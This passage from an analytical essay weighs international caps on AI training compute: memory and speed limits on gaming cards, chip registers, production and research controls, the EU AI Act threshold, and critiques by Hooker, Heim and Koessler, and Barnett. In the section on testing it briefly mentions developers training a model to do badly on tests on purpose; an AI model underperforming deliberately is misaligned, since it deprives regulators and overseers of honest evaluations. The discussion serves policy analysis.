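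If the rule halves what a developer can do with a given budget, it delays the crossing date by 2.6 years when only hardware grows, or by half a year when the cap also falls by two-thirds each year. The effect is smaller for gaming cards. Forty RTX 5090s reach the memory limit, while the speed limit would allow about 48 high-end cards, so the rule removes only about a sixth of the permitted speed. The memory limit matters more for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed.

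The memory limit should also stay meaningful longer than the speed limit. Memory on data-center chips has grown about 23% a year, while the speed of gaming cards has grown about 35%. At those rates, a single gaming card would match the speed of 16 H100s around 2038 but would not have 1,280 GB of memory until about 2043. Better ways to split a model among machines could make the memory limit less useful before then.

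The treaty text applies the limit to "accelerator memory", which would include the memory on gaming cards. The blog post describes the limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that data-center chips use and gaming cards don't. A negotiator who copied the blog post's phrase would exempt gaming cards from the limit.

### Putting gaming cards under the rules

Makers shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter of 2026, and owners already have between 134 and 269 million. For comparison, Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Sealing every new card would take almost 500 times that many seals each quarter.

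A register of only the strongest cards is more realistic. If one card in twenty had at least 24 GB of memory (a guess), governments would have to register about 560,000 cards a quarter. Countries register many more cars than that, but a car register works because cars are visible on the road. A card sits inside a computer, and its owner could sell it without telling anyone. Even an accurate register would show who owned a card but not what the owner was computing.

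Registering only new cards would leave out existing ones. If cards last five years and each year's cards add 1.35 times as much speed as the previous year's, the total speed of the unregistered stock would fall to about 58% of its starting level after three years and to almost nothing after five. Ordinary owners would replace their cards at about that pace, but a state that wanted a stockpile would keep its old cards and probably buy more before the register opened. Scher and colleagues reject a rule that covers only newly produced AI chips for a similar reason, because the number of unmonitored chips matters even if they are a small share of the total.

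Governments could instead ask dealers to report large purchases. The stockpile in the middle estimate has about 330,000 cards, so its buyer would be hard to overlook. The rule would not affect gamers, but it would also do nothing about volunteers, who already own their cards.

### Why the line between consumer and AI chips is hard to draw

Any rule that exempts consumer hardware has to define it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If consumer hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, it will close a threefold gap in less than four years and a tenfold gap in less than eight. A fixed limit on chip speed would start to cover gaming cards by about 2030.

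The draft already contains such a limit. It requires governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of chips faster than one H100. The best gaming card will probably pass that speed around 2029, and the clause would then apply to gamers without any change to its wording.

A limit could rise each year, for example by staying at a third of the speed of the best data-center chip. This would work while data-center chips kept improving. But the draft by Scher and colleagues also bans research on better AI chips, so data-center chips would stop improving and gaming cards would overtake the limit.

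Inspectors can also recognize today's AI chips by features other than speed, such as their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, although gaming cards have matrix circuits too. Makers can design chips to fall outside any test, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 to comply with American export rules. They can sell two slower chips in place of a fast one if the test is speed per chip, or call the chip a gaming card if the test is how it is advertised.

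Some tests of which chips count are harder to get around than others. The draft scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,824. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the score stays the same, and a maker can't lower it by quoting a different number format. A memory test is also harder to get around, because a chip with too little memory to count is worse for training.

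Scher and colleagues avoid most of the problem by counting total capacity instead of classifying each chip. They also suggest that governments could restrict research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if such hardware began to threaten verification. That would stop manufacturers from designing chips to get around the rules, but officials would have to limit the performance of gaming cards made by companies like Nvidia.

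### Controlling production

New chips are much easier to control than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and two or three of its plants probably make most AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' smallest features. The draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain this concentrated, because each additional country with advanced factories would make tracking harder. He doesn't expect a simpler way of making AI chips soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

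These controls apply to covered hardware, so on their own they hardly change the crossing date. To slow uncovered hardware, governments would have to limit consumer chips as well. Some of the same factories make phone chips, so inspectors would already be nearby. But the limits would burden everyone who buys a phone or a computer, and the benefit would be small if algorithms kept improving. If uncovered hardware were frozen and algorithms improved threefold a year, the state with gaming cards would match GPT-6 Astra in 1.8 years instead of 1.5, and the volunteers would match it in 7.6 years instead of 6.2.

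Scher and colleagues also discuss banning all new AI chips or destroying the existing ones. A country that broke the agreement might then take a decade or more to build what it needed, whereas it might otherwise start quickly. They decided against it because the world would lose chips that could run existing models, and because they believe inspectors could monitor the chips well enough.

### Restricting research

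Freezing algorithms has a much larger effect than freezing hardware. If uncovered hardware kept growing 1.3-fold a year but algorithms stopped improving, the state would need 7.6 years to match Astra, and the volunteers would need about 32 years. The cap could also stay where it was, so governments would not have to keep extending it to more home computers.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more efficient training, on training across many separate locations, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so governments could interview them and track where they work. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a study of more than 20 ways to check compliance, from reviews of training code to international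 search warrants. The study finds that whistleblower protection would be the easiest to introduce, since it needs no new technology.

A single discovery could undo years of such work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. That is equivalent to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, or seven and a half years of growth in uncovered hardware. Steady progress would give officials time to adjust the cap, but a jump like this might come without warning.

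A publication ban would also face legal objections. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, even outside the government, and it is unclear whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing methods that are useful for hospitals as well as for superintelligence would be harder to defend in court.

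Interviews with researchers also become less useful if AI systems do the research. Barnett considers this one of the main threats to any agreement, and expects governments to struggle to verify that a rival has no secret state laboratory, even if none exists.

### Accepting an end date

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. The conditions they suggest for ending it include years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They accept that the agreement might fail sooner, and that leaders might then have to choose between letting a secret project beat them to superintelligence and openly racing to build it.

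The crossing dates do not support relying on a cap for decades, at least without much wider coverage or effective limits on research. A cap could still be useful for five or ten years. The team thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve the alignment problem. Governments could use the time to study dangerous capabilities and build better ways to monitor chips. A cap of this length would also spare them from inspecting home computers.

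If the cap had a fixed end date, companies and governments would buy chips and keep their research teams ready for that day, and the race could restart faster than it stopped. Making the date depend on measurements avoids part of this problem. For example, governments could agree to renegotiate when their estimate of the largest uncovered run reached a quarter of the cap. If the gap closes 3.9-fold a year, that gives them about one year's notice. But the middle estimate for the volunteer network is already 23% of the cap in the Scher draft, so this trigger would go off almost as soon as the treaty began.

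Agreements with a known gap have worked before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and it still ended most testing in the atmosphere. The comparison is imperfect, since underground tests did not produce the fallout that had worried the public, while a dangerous model is just as dangerous wherever someone trains it.

### The European Union's updating clause

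The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test it and report serious incidents, but may still release it. *Article 51* of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law.

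The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, when the official text still set it at 10^25 despite including amendments to other parts of the Act. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler had counted one officially reported model above it and perhaps a handful of others.

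The clause leaves unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. If the threshold is supposed to mark a fixed capability, threefold yearly algorithmic progress since 2023 would lower it to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it is supposed to mark the most advanced models, it would rise in proportion to their training compute, which grew from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 to 10^27 for Astra, and would now be about 5 × 10^26. The two answers differ more than a thousandfold. Heim and Koessler read the Act as referring to the most advanced models at any given time, which favors the higher number. They also criticize the reference to hardware efficiency, because cheaper chips let more people train a model of a given size but don't make that model more dangerous.

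The United States had a similar rule. A 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and required the commerce secretary to update it regularly. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In a study of the EU threshold for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025), which published it. Reviews help only if someone acts on them. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could immediately change the cap, the cluster threshold or the research rules in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so the previous terms would return if they disagreed. Negotiators could instead write a yearly reduction in the cap into the treaty and require a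 joint decision to stop it, so that the cap would keep falling by default. They would have to agree on the rate in advance, though published estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.6-fold to 20-fold a year or more.

### Whether compute is the right thing to limit

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, criticized the whole approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models and regulate harmless ones. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and much of a model's improvement now comes after the main training run.

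Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They defend thresholds only as a first filter to pick out the few models that regulators should examine closely. Tests of what each of those models can do should then determine what its developer must do. They also think stricter rules should have higher thresholds. The Scher draft does the reverse, combining the strictest rule (a ban) with the lowest cap.

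MIRI replies that testing comes too late, because a developer can only test a model that already exists. Heim and Koessler also list problems with testing that support MIRI's position. Developers can choose tests that make their models look good or train a model to do badly on purpose, and outsiders find abilities much harder to check than compute. For rules about ordinary models, Heim and Koessler's two-stage system seems clearly better than a cap. The case for a cap depends on believing that one dangerous model could do irreversible harm before anyone finished testing it.

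Evidence since 2024 has favored Hooker on models below the frontier. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored twice as high as GPT-4 on a science test with 27 times less training compute. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after the main training run to leave large differences in compute mostly intact, which now looks too optimistic. Compute still matters at the frontier, where Astra, the model with the largest known training run, scores 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 144 for the much smaller Chinese models that matched each other in the forecasting test.

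Regulators could also cap "effective compute", which is the actual FLOP multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Such a cap would automatically allow fewer actual FLOP as algorithms improved. But the gain depends on the performance test used to measure it, and researchers' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Inspectors would therefore find it harder to agree on effective compute than on FLOP, which they can count from a chip's records.

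### Acting before there is a warning

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments are gradually losing the ability to restrain AI, even if they later decide they must. He lists 15 ways this could happen and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He thinks they could recover from a failure of chip monitoring or a rival's refusal to allow inspections, but would struggle to regain control of chips that have spread too widely to track. He rates continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a method or prove that every copy of a model is gone.

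Barnett also thinks there will be no clear warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He therefore wants governments to start now with steps that cost little and would not stop anyone from training a model today. Governments would find out where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips.

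The date when uncovered hardware will reach a stated cap is a partial answer to Barnett's claim about warnings. Governments can estimate that date years ahead and update the estimate each quarter from shipment figures. Barnett's argument is strongest on the level of compute at which a model becomes dangerous, which governments can't estimate this way. They could therefore see a cap failing without knowing how much that mattered.

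His proposals also would not apply to most uncovered hardware. By tracking AI chips, governments would learn about the machines that a treaty covers, and about any that smugglers had moved, but nothing about gaming cards. Tracking would still help with the crossing date, because a government that knew where its AI chips were could concentrate its inspectors on everything else. A government could also stop tracking later if the danger turned out to be small, whereas one that waited to start could not easily recover chips that had already spread.

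The main reply to Barnett is that a government that can locate every AI chip and limit who may own one also gains control over its own citizens and companies. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty like theirs could serve authoritarian purposes, but answer that a race would be worse because a handful of people might end up in control of a superintelligence. That answer persuades only people who think superintelligence is near. For anyone else, location reporting is a modest burden when it applies to data-center chips, but not when it applies to gaming cards at home.
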